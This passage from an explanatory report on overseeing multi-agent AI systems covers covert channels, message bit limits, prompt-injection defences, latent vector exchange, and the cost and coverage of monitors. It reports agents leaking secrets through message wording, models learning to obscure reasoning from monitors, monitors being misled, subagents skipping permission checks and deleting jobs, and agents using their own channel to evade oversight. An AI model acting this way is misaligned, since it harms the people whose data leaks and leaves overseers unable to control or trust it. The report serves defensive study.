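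He also required that a confined program keep nothing between calls and call only programs that are trusted or also confined. The hospital's agents would meet neither requirement, because they share a memory, and the booking worker, which receives what the records worker found, can write letters to people outside.

### Counting the bits

A message chosen from *m* permitted values carries at most log₂ *m* bits. If the message names one of 16 departments, the limit is 4 bits, because four yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one of 16. Free text has a much higher limit. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of other ways for agents to communicate, puts the maximum for a single token at about 15 to 17 bits.

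| What the records worker may send | Permitted values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the patient needs a follow-up | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of 16 departments | 16 | 4 bits |
| A department, one of 4 appointment lengths and one of 8 deadlines | 512 | 9 bits |
| Any ten-digit number | 10 billion | about 33 bits |
| 100 tokens of free text | practically unlimited | about 1,500 bits |

Ordinary sentences carry much less information than they could, because a reader can predict many of the words. But an overseer who doesn't trust the sender has to plan for the maximum. Booking Ms Lopez's appointment takes nine bits, and a short paragraph can carry more than 150 times as many.

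The limit applies to each message, so the hospital must also limit how many messages the worker sends. A ten-digit insurance number is too long for one nine-bit message but fits into four. The sender can also convey information through timing. If the recipient can tell in which second of a minute a message arrived, this adds almost six bits, more than the choice of department provides. The messaging software can remove most of this extra capacity by delivering messages at fixed times, though this causes some delay.

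The format check that filters out malformed replies also limits how much information a message can carry, but only if each field allows few values. A single free-text field, such as one labelled "reason", would remove that limit.

### When the secret is a single bit

A nine-bit message can reveal whether a patient has HIV, even though it is far too small to contain ten years of medical notes. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that this matters more for AI agents than it did for the programs Lampson had in mind. An ordinary program has no reason to send a damaging fact rather than a random fragment of the record, but a capable agent can work out which fact would do the most harm and use its limited capacity to send that. The recipient may not need to be told which fact is meant, because both agents know what outsiders would most like to find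 out.

According to Schroeder de Witt, capping how many bits a channel can carry limits the harm only if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender isn't choosing strategically what to leak, the two agents lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a damaging fact, or the remaining capacity is too small for even the most damaging fact. The last condition is easy to meet when the harm comes from leaking a whole database. But when the harm comes from leaking one diagnosis, the channel has to carry almost nothing about it, and Schroeder de Witt doubts anyone can guarantee this in general.

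So a simple limit on bits protects the hospital well against bulk theft but does very little to protect any one sensitive fact. To protect that fact, the hospital has to make the message depend only on the task.

### Reducing a message to the decision it conveys

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* proves that even a monitor that reads every message may be unable to rule out a leak if it can't link each message to what the sender knew. The paper's remedy doesn't depend on the monitor finding a leak.

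In the experiment, an agent read a synthetic report of a technical incident and wrote a short message saying what kind of fault it was and how severe. A fixed program read the message and sent the incident along one of 16 routes. The report also contained administrative details that the routing didn't need. The agent's instructions prohibited it from disclosing these details, but even with no attacker involved, it stated at least one in 18.8% of its honest messages.

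The remedy places a small trusted program between the agent and the recipient. The program reads the message exactly as the recipient would, works out which route it indicates, and discards the original text. It sends the recipient a fixed phrase for that route, or a fixed rejection if the message indicates none. The recipient can receive only 17 possible messages, so each one can carry just over 4 bits at most.

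The recipient's decisions don't change, because it was already ignoring everything except the route. The researchers compared its decisions with and without the program 57,344 times and found no difference. A message that would have misrouted an incident without the program still does so with it.

The researchers also tested a sender that deliberately leaked one private yes-or-no fact. Someone who knew how to read its original messages recovered the fact in all 8,192 test rounds. After the program reduced the messages to standard form, the same method was right 49.95% of the time, about the same as guessing.

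No other way of reading the standard messages could have done much better. Each incident has one correct route. When the agent names that route, the recipient gets the same phrase whatever the private fact is, so the phrase reveals nothing further about the fact. The fact can affect the message only when the agent names a wrong route or none, which happened in 115 rounds, or 1.4%. If both answers are equally likely for every route, nobody can guess the fact correctly from the message more than 51.4% of the time. The message can reveal at most twice the error rate, or 0.028 bits of the fact's one bit.

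This holds for any sender, even one that shares a secret code with the recipient, as long as the standard-form program is trustworthy. A sender can leak more only by making more routing mistakes. The overseer can therefore check a sample of routes against the incidents, which is much easier than looking for hidden meaning in the wording.

The result depends heavily on the task because the bound covers only what the correct decision doesn't already reveal. In the hospital, the booking worker learns a good deal about Ms Lopez's health from a message that says "diabetes clinic", and no standard form can prevent that while the worker has to know which clinic to book. The hospital could use broader categories, but then the booking worker might not be able to choose the right room.

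The task also needs one correct answer. If twenty or thirty minutes would suit Ms Lopez's appointment equally well, the records worker can use its choice between them to pass on hidden information, just as Lampson's program could by adjusting the bill. Fixed rules for setting the length from the medical need would remove that choice.

The bound also grows with each message the agent writes about the same patient. At 0.028 bits per message, it reaches a full bit after about 36 messages. It then no longer guarantees anything about a yes-or-no fact, although the real leak may still be tiny.

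The experiment used one small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and 64 synthetic reports. The mathematical bound doesn't depend on the model, but the error rate does, and it would probably be higher on a harder task. The researchers exclude recipients that need free text.

### Messages too narrow for an instruction

Restricting messages can also stop an attacker's instruction from spreading. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a design in which one agent reads untrusted material but can't act on it. This agent may send only certain types of data, such as whole numbers or true-or-false values, to a second agent that can act but never sees the material. These types of data can't contain a command.

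In the hospital, limiting what messages can carry would have stopped the laboratory's note about freeing the 9:20 slot, which passed every identity and permission check. If the records worker can report only a department, a length and a deadline, it cannot say that a slot must be freed, even if nobody recognises the note as an attack.

Limiting the type of data doesn't limit the amount, though. A whole number of unlimited length can't carry an instruction, but its digits could encode an entire medical record. A design that protects against both injection and leaks needs small ranges as well as safe types. Neither restriction prevents false values. The note could still cause the records worker to mark a routine case as urgent, and the booking worker would have no reason to doubt it.

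### What agents lose when they can't explain

Suppose one agent checks a patient's medication and another checks her blood tests, and each may report only "concern" or "no concern". The drug is safe for most people and the test result is only slightly unusual, so both report no concern. Together, the two facts mean that the drug is harming her kidneys. Both agents followed the format, but it kept them from reporting the details that would have revealed the harm when combined.

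*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates this kind of failure from two others. A format may be unable to preserve what a joint decision needs, an agent may fail to pick out the relevant evidence, or the recipient may misuse what it gets. Free text removes only the first problem, so an agent that can write anything may still leave out the blood test.

Agents also can't ask questions that the designer didn't anticipate. A booking worker that receives "within a fortnight", for example, can't find out whether fifteen days would do. *Twin Agent* (2026) similarly describes designs in which an agent fixes its plan before anyone looks at untrusted material as less suitable for long jobs such as software engineering, where agents have to keep examining results and changing their approach. Programmers' agents must also exchange code, which no short list of permitted values can replace.

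*CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on fixed formats. Each agent in the test had an encrypted message and the key to another agent's message. To read its own message, an agent had to send it through its neighbours to the agent with the right key and get the answer back. The agents communicated either by filling in fixed fields or by writing freely. The table gives the results for the five most successful models with 25 agents arranged in a ring. Completing the task took at least 600 messages, but runs in which some agents failed could use fewer.

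| Model | Agents that succeeded, fixed fields | Agents that succeeded, free text | Messages, fixed fields | Messages, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57% | 47% | 624 | 1,073 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75% | 93% | 702 | 720 |
| Gemma4-31B | 89% | 77% | 597 | 1,078 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69% | 99% | 600 | 691 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 729 | 947 |

Across all the arrangements, free text raised average success for seven of the eleven models and lowered it for four. It didn't always take more messages. When the agents were arranged in a line, GLM-5.2 sent 573 messages with free text and 1,248 with fixed fields, of which 45% were duplicates. Because the fields had fixed meanings, Kostromin and colleagues could count duplicates automatically and tell whether an agent had dropped a request or sent it the wrong way, which helps in investigating failures.

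Each setting had only three runs, so small differences mean little. Most models did better with free text, even though the task should have suited fixed fields unusually well because the agents knew the procedure in advance and had nothing to negotiate. This is a reason not to assume that a tidy format makes agents more reliable. It is weaker evidence about limiting information, because the fixed fields still carried the encrypted message itself.

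*MAS-PromptBench* (2026) gives a more favourable result for structured messages. It compares free text, messages with a few labelled slots, and stricter messages whose slots accept only set options. Tuning the agents' instructions improved results by 4.3 with the strict messages, by 2.4 with the labelled slots, and least with free text. These figures measure how much tuning helped, not which kind of message worked best. They suggest that a team that switches to strict messages should also rewrite its agents' instructions.

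A designer can avoid some of the loss by letting an agent handle data it can't read. In one of the designs that *Twin Agent* describes, the agent that takes actions receives only a placeholder, and ordinary software fills in the real value when the action is carried out. The hospital's booking worker could ask for a letter to "patient address 1" without seeing where Ms Lopez lives. This works for data that the agent only has to pass along, but not for data it has to think about, such as the blood tests.

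The hospital could also reserve one permitted value for cases that don't fit the form. When the worker used it, the worker's explanation would go to a person or a judge model before any other agent saw it. Most bookings would not need to be read, and the unusual ones could still be handled. If half the cases didn't fit, the form would be too narrow.

### Agents that exchange vectors instead of words

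Some researchers are instead trying to let messages carry more. When an agent writes a message, its model turns internal numbers into words one token at a time, and the recipient's model turns the words back into numbers. Both steps take time. In latent communication, the sender passes on the numbers themselves, usually as its key-value cache. This cache stores vectors (lists of numbers) for the text a model has processed, so that the model doesn't have to process it again.

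*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind called LatentMAS. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence, and only the solver writes any text. On nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and programming, the system produced 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens than agents that wrote to one another, and ran about four times as fast. Accuracy rose by up to 14.6%, though for agents working in sequence the average gain over text was only 2.8%.

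LatentMAS uses the same model for every agent. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) introduces CacheFuse, which passes caches between models of different sizes and abilities. The receiving model began its answer up to 12.2 times sooner than with text, and accuracy rose by up to 8.6 percentage points without extra training.

It is less clear that the gains in accuracy come from what the agents tell each other. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, gave recipients in LatentMAS the cache from a different question. On the standard benchmarks they tested with the Qwen3 models, this changed accuracy by less than 2.8 points. On a set of medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while using the cache from a different question lowered it by 0.4. Having a well-formed cache evidently helped, but which question it came from hardly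 mattered.

The result changed when the recipient needed facts that only the sender had. Cheng and colleagues gave the sender four names, each with a made-up code word, and asked the recipient which name went with a given word. The recipient running on Qwen3-8B answered correctly every time with the right cache, but only about a quarter of the time, the rate expected from guessing, with a cache that didn't contain the answer. So the vectors can carry private facts accurately, even though the usual benchmarks don't show it.

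When the recipient was given a cache from another question, its answer matched that question about 64% of the time. If the hospital's booking worker received the cache for the wrong Maria Lopez, it might act on that cache just as readily, and there would be no message in which anyone could spot the mix-up.

### What is left for an inspector

A cache can carry far more than a nine-bit message. Liu estimates the raw capacity of a single internal vector at more than 40,000 bits, and a cache holds vectors for every token at every layer of the model. The recipient can't use all of that capacity, but the sender doesn't choose what the cache includes. If the records worker has read Ms Lopez's whole file, its cache contains traces of all of it, even if the worker would have written only one sentence about it.

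Rules, judge models and paraphrasers all need text, so none of the methods that read messages works directly on a cache. The detectors for vector exchange described earlier look for unusual patterns but don't show what one agent told another. Investigators also lose the written record they would normally review after a failure. The boundary monitor is less affected because final answers and tool calls must still be in a form that people and outside systems can use.

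In *LCGuard*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) try to remove the private information from the cache before it reaches the next agent. They train a filter against an adversary, a second model that tries to reconstruct the sender's private data from what the filter lets through. On AgentLeak's scenarios, with a small Qwen model and three agents in sequence, the leak rate fell from 75% to 18%. The task completion score fell only slightly, from 0.640 to 0.629, and a separate helpfulness score fell from 0.76 to 0.70.

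That is a large improvement, but it isn't a limit in Lampson's sense, because the filter's results depend on the adversary that Asif and colleagues trained, and a better adversary might recover more. By contrast, a message with 512 permitted values can't carry more than nine bits, whatever the recipient does.

Liu recommends a mixed channel for cases where people need to audit the agents. The sender adds a short readable statement to the vectors, and a cryptographic seal ties the two together. The seal can show that nobody altered the vectors on the way, but not that the statement describes them truthfully, so an inspector who reads only the statement is relying on the sender's account.

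Few organisations have to make this choice yet. Customers who rent closed models can't exchange caches, for the same reason they can't use probes. Exchanging caches also saves time only when it avoids more work than the transfer creates, and Liu warns that it can be slower for short prompts or over slow networks. The hospital's records worker could send a department, a length and a deadline in a few tokens. Replacing such short messages with vectors would save very little writing, and the hospital would lose both the limit and the readable record.

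## What inspection costs and where it is worth paying for

When a message can't be reduced to a few permitted values, an overseer has to decide whether reading it is worth the cost. A language model can read a message for a fraction of a cent, but handling its false alarms usually costs far more. The cost of false alarms therefore largely determines which channels are worth inspecting.

### The price of reading

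The cost of inspecting messages depends on how much the agents write, so a large number of possible pairs doesn't by itself make inspection impractical. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, or almost 50 million if there are 10,000 agents, but most of those pairs may never exchange a message.

Pramod and colleagues give the main cost of monitoring one task with a language model as

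(tokens read × price per token read) + (tokens written × price per token written × verdicts per check).

The last factor accounts for some monitors judging the same text several times and averaging the scores. Prices differ roughly tenfold between small and large models.

Rereading earlier messages can raise the cost even more. Suppose the agents exchange 100 messages of 500 tokens each. A monitor that reads each message once reads 50,000 tokens. If it rereads the whole conversation whenever a message arrives, it reads about 2.5 million, fifty times as many. Rereading only after every tenth message reduces the total to 275,000 and still lets the monitor connect messages that look harmless separately, though it may do so several messages late.

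*PowerLens* (2026), a study of agents that manage a phone's power settings, reports the cost of a model call roughly as large as a message check. An agent that verified proposed changes read 2,518 tokens and wrote 76. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive model, the call cost $0.0009 and took 2.4 seconds. At the same prices, a check that reads 5,000 tokens and writes 200 would cost $0.002.

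At that rate, reading the output of even a very large group of agents is affordable. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics, using about 10,000 coordinated agents that worked for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens. One person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them all. Gemini 2.5 Flash could read them once for about $39,000, although it might not understand the mathematics.

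Investigating an incident costs much more than screening messages. METR and Redwood Research used $400,000 of API credits to study the July attack, which comes to over $300 for each of about 1,300 transcripts if none of the credits went to reading the message archive. METR also used the credits for experiments, so the figure is a poor guide to the price of routine monitoring, but it does show how expensive it can be to investigate an alarm.

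### Computing power and delay

If someone is waiting for the result, the delay can cost more than the reading. If the clerk's time costs $30 an hour and the clerk does nothing else while waiting, each 2.4-second check wastes two cents of the clerk's time, ten times the $0.002 cost of the reading. An overnight job avoids this cost because nobody is waiting for it.

Probes avoid most of the delay. *MCAIR* (2026) describes a probe-based monitor and reports that scoring a model call takes less than 0.2 milliseconds. The full delay is longer, because that figure excludes copying the activations from the graphics processor and any correction that follows.

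In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) used a probe to predict whether an agent was about to take an action it had no permission for. The probe needed about a hundred-millionth of the agent's computing power. A language model that read the agent's chain of thought needed about a billion times as much as the probe, or roughly ten times as much as the agent. OpenAI's system of small detectors and larger investigators uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

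The probe costs less to run than the language model but was slightly worse at separating violations from harmless actions just before the action, with an AUROC of 0.94. It also flagged 7% to 14% of critical actions that the agent was allowed to take, so it needs a second check behind it. Fayyazi and colleagues sent repeated flags to an approver and tested this on Google's Gemma 4, starting from points just before it had previously broken the rules. Violations fell from 70% to 9%, and the agent still completed all its authorised work. When a second model acted as approver and passed only unclear cases to a person, that person saw a quarter of the requests.

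### A thousand false alarms

Suppose agents send 100,000 messages, of which 100 are bad. A monitor with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% flags 90 bad messages and 999 harmless ones. Its precision is about 8%, so a person who checks the alarms finds nothing wrong in about eleven of every twelve.

Suppose a stronger model rereads only the flagged messages, confirming 90% of the bad ones and dismissing 95% of the false alarms. It costs $0.10 per message, compared with $0.002 for the first check. A person then reviews each remaining alarm, at a cost of $5 in time.

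| | One check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|
| Bad messages flagged, out of 100 | 90 | 81 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 999 | 50 |
| Precision | 8% | 62% |
| Cost of reading | $200 | $309 |
| Cost of handling the alarms | $5,445 | $655 |

The second check costs $109 and saves almost $4,800, but nine more bad messages get through. Using the stronger model on every message would cost $10,000 for reading alone.

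This benefit is also smaller when the two models make the same mistakes. If both flag the same harmless phrases, the second might dismiss only half of the false alarms, and precision would be 14%. In the hospital, the second model could also read the clerk's original request, which would explain many odd-looking messages.

A first monitor that raises fewer false alarms may simply be flagging very little. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), some of the models that missed the most misbehaviour also raised relatively few false alarms. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed less but raised somewhat more false alarms.

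Anthropic used two-stage checking to search its records for models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, or about 2%, for closer review. Anthropic still didn't find an incident from January until August.

### Fifty transcripts a week

Pistillo and colleagues worked out that Anthropic's routine monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. This is an efficient use of a small team if those 50 are the ones that most need a person to read them.

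It is hard to tell from outside whether they are. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examines how AI companies review their agents' work afterwards. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but not how often those attacks pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. It acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated its summarising and human-review stages.

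Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. Airport security already does something similar by projecting images of imaginary weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. The hospital could occasionally insert a message with an invented patient's record and see whether anyone reports it. Reviewers may try harder if they suspect a test, so the result would probably overstate somewhat how much they usually catch.

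A small team can also fall behind suddenly. If one incident raised 5,000 alarms and the team read 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. The team would presumably work faster in an emergency, but the agents could keep acting in the meantime.

An agent can keep running for hours even when a person reviews the alarm promptly. Pistillo and colleagues describe an OpenAI incident in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alarm three minutes later, but the run didn't end for another two and a half hours. A faster monitor would have saved at most 15 minutes.

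### An archive worth stealing

A monitor that compares messages sent days apart has to store them. If the hospital makes 1,000 bookings a day with four messages each, a 30-day archive holds 120,000 messages, many of which may include a diagnosis. Like a device that decrypts network traffic, the archive gathers private data in one place.

The hospital can roughly estimate the cost of this risk. If the archive has a 1% chance of leaking each year and a leak would cost $1 million, the expected loss is $10,000 a year, or about $0.007 for each message the agents send. That is more than three times the cost of reading the message.

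Anthropic faces the same choice with its customers' data. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report, describes a plan to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. Each request in a cyberattack may look harmless, and Anthropic has caught several attacks on its customers only by comparing many requests over time. But some customers chose the service on the terms that Anthropic keeps none of their data, and heavily regulated organisations are likely to object to the plan, according to the blog.

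The hospital could delete the text of unflagged messages after a day and keep only the sender, recipient, time and size. A monitor could still reconstruct a request that someone had split into three messages an hour apart, but it would miss one spread over a week unless the traffic pattern revealed it.

### Monitors that misread and agents that learn

A judge model has to read text that an attacker may have written. In a three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring, METR (2026) found simple ways to mislead the monitors, and these worked reliably even when the monitor had been warned. The hospital can limit the damage by giving its judge no tools and no power to override fixed rules. A misled judge could then let a bad message through, but it couldn't send patient data anywhere itself.

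Training creates a problem that develops more slowly. If developers reward a model for raising no alarms, it can earn the reward by behaving well or by writing in a way the monitor doesn't flag, and training reinforces both equally. Fayyazi and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model trained against a chain-of-thought monitor learned to obscure its reasoning.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that configuration mistakes caused some training runs to reward or penalise models partly for what they wrote in their reasoning. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one such error, which affected 8% of training episodes. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them. It has since added a monitor to some of these environments,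 designed so that models have no incentive to evade it.

Something similar can happen at a company that never trains a model. If the hospital's staff keep rewording the agents' instructions until the alarms stop, they may end up with messages that merely avoid setting off the monitor. They could guard against this by keeping a second monitor that they never use when adjusting the instructions, and occasionally comparing the two monitors' results.

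### What companies leave unread

A monitor can't catch anything in traffic it doesn't receive. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that less than 0.1% of its traffic goes unmonitored. That figure may have been accurate, but it dates from March 2026 and covers only OpenAI's internal coding agents. It did not cover the cybersecurity tests behind the July attack. OpenAI has since begun to monitor those tests.

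METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring, announced on 25 March 2026, covered only some of the company's internal systems. The tester, David Rein, found that a bug had left calls to subagents unmonitored. Anthropic fixed the bug within 24 hours. Charnock and colleagues write that the monitoring also did not cover traffic from outside Claude Code, the company's coding agent, but METR says only that such traffic was much less likely to be monitored.

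The gap in subagent calls matters a great deal for a group of agents, because a company could read everything its coordinators did and still see none of the work they delegated. Rein suspected that another 5 to 20 basic faults remained. He expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but thought it much less likely to catch any particular attack.

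Subagents went unmonitored again in a later case, for a different reason. According to the blog's account of the August report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not being logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start subagents that skipped the usual permission checks. Nobody noticed the subagents until one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. It now has controls that would very likely have stopped the subagents from skipping the checks.

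The same blog lists how much of each kind of internal traffic Anthropic's monitors read in the period up to July.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
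| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Coverage in the first row is less complete than "All" suggests, because a monitor that reads only a worker's output can't see the instruction the worker was following. At the 0.2% rate, a fault would have to occur in about 350 transcripts before the monitor had an even chance of reading one of them. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all happened in this part of its traffic. On 31 August the company announced that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

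### When inspection pays

An overseer can compare the expected benefit of inspecting a message with its expected cost. Inspection pays on a channel where

pLD > c + fh.

Here p is the chance that a message starts a harm, and L is the loss if the harm happens. D is how much reading the message raises the chance of preventing the harm, compared with boundary monitoring alone. The cost of reading a message is c, the false-alarm rate is f, and the cost of handling an alarm is h. Handling true alarms also costs something, but harmful messages are normally so rare that this hardly affects the total.

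D is lower than the monitor's recall. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of harmful messages, acts in time on 90% of those, and the boundary would have missed 70% of the harms the monitor stops. Then D is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.5. If the monitor reads the log an hour later, D may be close to zero for a leaked record but still high for an appointment three weeks away.

Suppose one message in 100,000 starts a harm, so p is 0.00001. Let D be 0.5, c $0.002, f 1% and h $5. Inspection then costs $0.052 per message. If the harm would cause a $100,000 loss, the expected benefit is $0.50 per message, so inspection is worth paying for. If the loss would be $1,000, the benefit is only $0.005, which is less than the cost. Inspection breaks even at a loss of $10,400.

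False alarms account for $0.05 of the $0.052 cost per message, so halving the false-alarm rate would almost halve the cost, while using a free model would change the decision very little. Adding the second check from the earlier example lowers the cost to $0.0055 per message and D to 0.45. Inspection is then worth its cost for any loss above about $1,200.

Nobody knows p precisely, and a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. After 300,000 messages without a harm, an operator can be 95% confident only that p is below about one in 100,000, and only if somebody would have noticed the harm. It may be easier to calculate how high p must be for inspection to pay. With a loss of $100,000 and the single check, inspection pays if more than about one message in a million starts a harm. At 4,000 messages a day, that is one harm every 250 days, a rate the hospital's staff can probably judge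 better than an abstract probability.

Reading a random tenth of the messages before delivery cuts both the expected benefit and the cost by nine tenths, so sampling isn't worthwhile on that basis if reading every message isn't. Sampling is more useful for finding faults that recur, because the operator can fix a fault found in one message before it causes more harm. D should include that future benefit.

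L, the loss from a bad message, should include all of the message's later effects. If one bad instruction can reach every agent in the group, the loss is far greater than the damage done by its first reader. D, the chance of detection, falls when an attacker learns which channels the monitor reads and moves to another. In the July attack, D was zero for a monitor reading official messages, because the agents used their own channel.

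### The hospital's four channels

The invented values below show how the rule separates channels within a small group. A single check costs $0.052 per message, as before, and two checks cost $0.0055.

| Channel | p | L | D | Expected benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records worker's reports | 1 in 10,000 | $20,000 | 0.6 | $1.20 | Inspect |
| Notes in shared memory | 1 in 20,000 | $10,000 | 0.5 | $0.25 | Inspect |
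| Coordinator's instructions to the booking worker | 1 in 50,000 | $5,000 | 0.3 | $0.03 | Inspect only with two checks |
| Booking worker's confirmations | 1 in 100,000 | $500 | 0.2 | $0.001 | Leave to the boundary |

The records worker's reports come first because they can contain a whole medical record, as happened in AgentLeak's healthcare audit, and because the worker reads text from outside laboratories. A note in shared memory may mislead all three agents for months. The coordinator's instructions could cause just as much trouble, but the calendar offers another chance to catch a wrong booking, so D is lower. A false confirmation from the booking worker is a nuisance, and the calendar would expose it.

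Instead of paying to read the messages, the hospital could also limit the records worker to a department, a length and a deadline. The most serious remaining mistake may then be a report on the wrong patient. A judge model would almost never notice this, so D would be close to zero and inspection would no longer be worth its cost. Comparing the patient number with the clerk's request would be a better check, because it needs no language model and should raise few false alarms.

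The rule doesn't determine the hospital's legal duties. If privacy law forbids giving the diagnosis to the booking worker, the hospital has to prevent that even if prevention costs more than the expected fine. It can still use the rule to choose the cheapest way to comply, which will often be to limit what the message contains. The rule is also a poor guide to losses an organisation could not survive, because it averages losses over many messages, when a single message could be enough to close the organisation.

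### Published guidance on where to look

The published guidance helps with parts of this calculation but doesn't give a figure. In an August 2026 framework prepared for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort groups of agents into three tiers by who governs them. In the first, one organisation controls every agent. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

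The hospital's three agents belong in the first tier, so the hospital can inspect any message between them. If an insurer's agent joins, the group moves into the second tier, and the hospital needs the insurer's agreement to see that agent's own record or to stop it. D falls unless the two organisations agree on this in advance. If the booking worker also talks to patients' own AI assistants, some of its conversations belong in the third tier, where the hospital can do little beyond limiting what its own agents accept and reveal.

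AWS recommends trust zones, which limit who may instruct whom, and its advice on them doesn't include reading the messages. The zones are still a useful guide to L, because an instruction that enters a privileged zone can usually do the most damage. The hospital could put the power to cancel appointments in a privileged zone, inspect the instructions that enter it and leave routine bookings uninspected.

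Charnock and colleagues come closest to saying which traffic to read. They note that developers often apply cheap monitors widely and keep stronger ones for riskier activity. They want outside assessors to check whether monitoring covers calls to subagents, test runs, and work that involves sensitive data or live systems. This fits the rule, under which expensive checks are easier to justify where p and L are high. Checking coverage also guards against leaving a channel out of the calculation, an error that can't be found by applying the rule.

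When outside organisations test its models with reduced safeguards, Anthropic recommends that they continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, not just its messages. It also asks them to tell the monitor what the test permits and to stop the run if the model goes beyond that. These tests have a high p and a potentially enormous L, so broad monitoring is easy to justify.

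The calculation also goes out of date when the group changes. AWS advises organisations to raise an alarm whenever a configuration change opens an unauthorised connection between zones. If a software update let the records worker write directly to the booking worker, the hospital would have a fifth, unmonitored channel with its own p and L.
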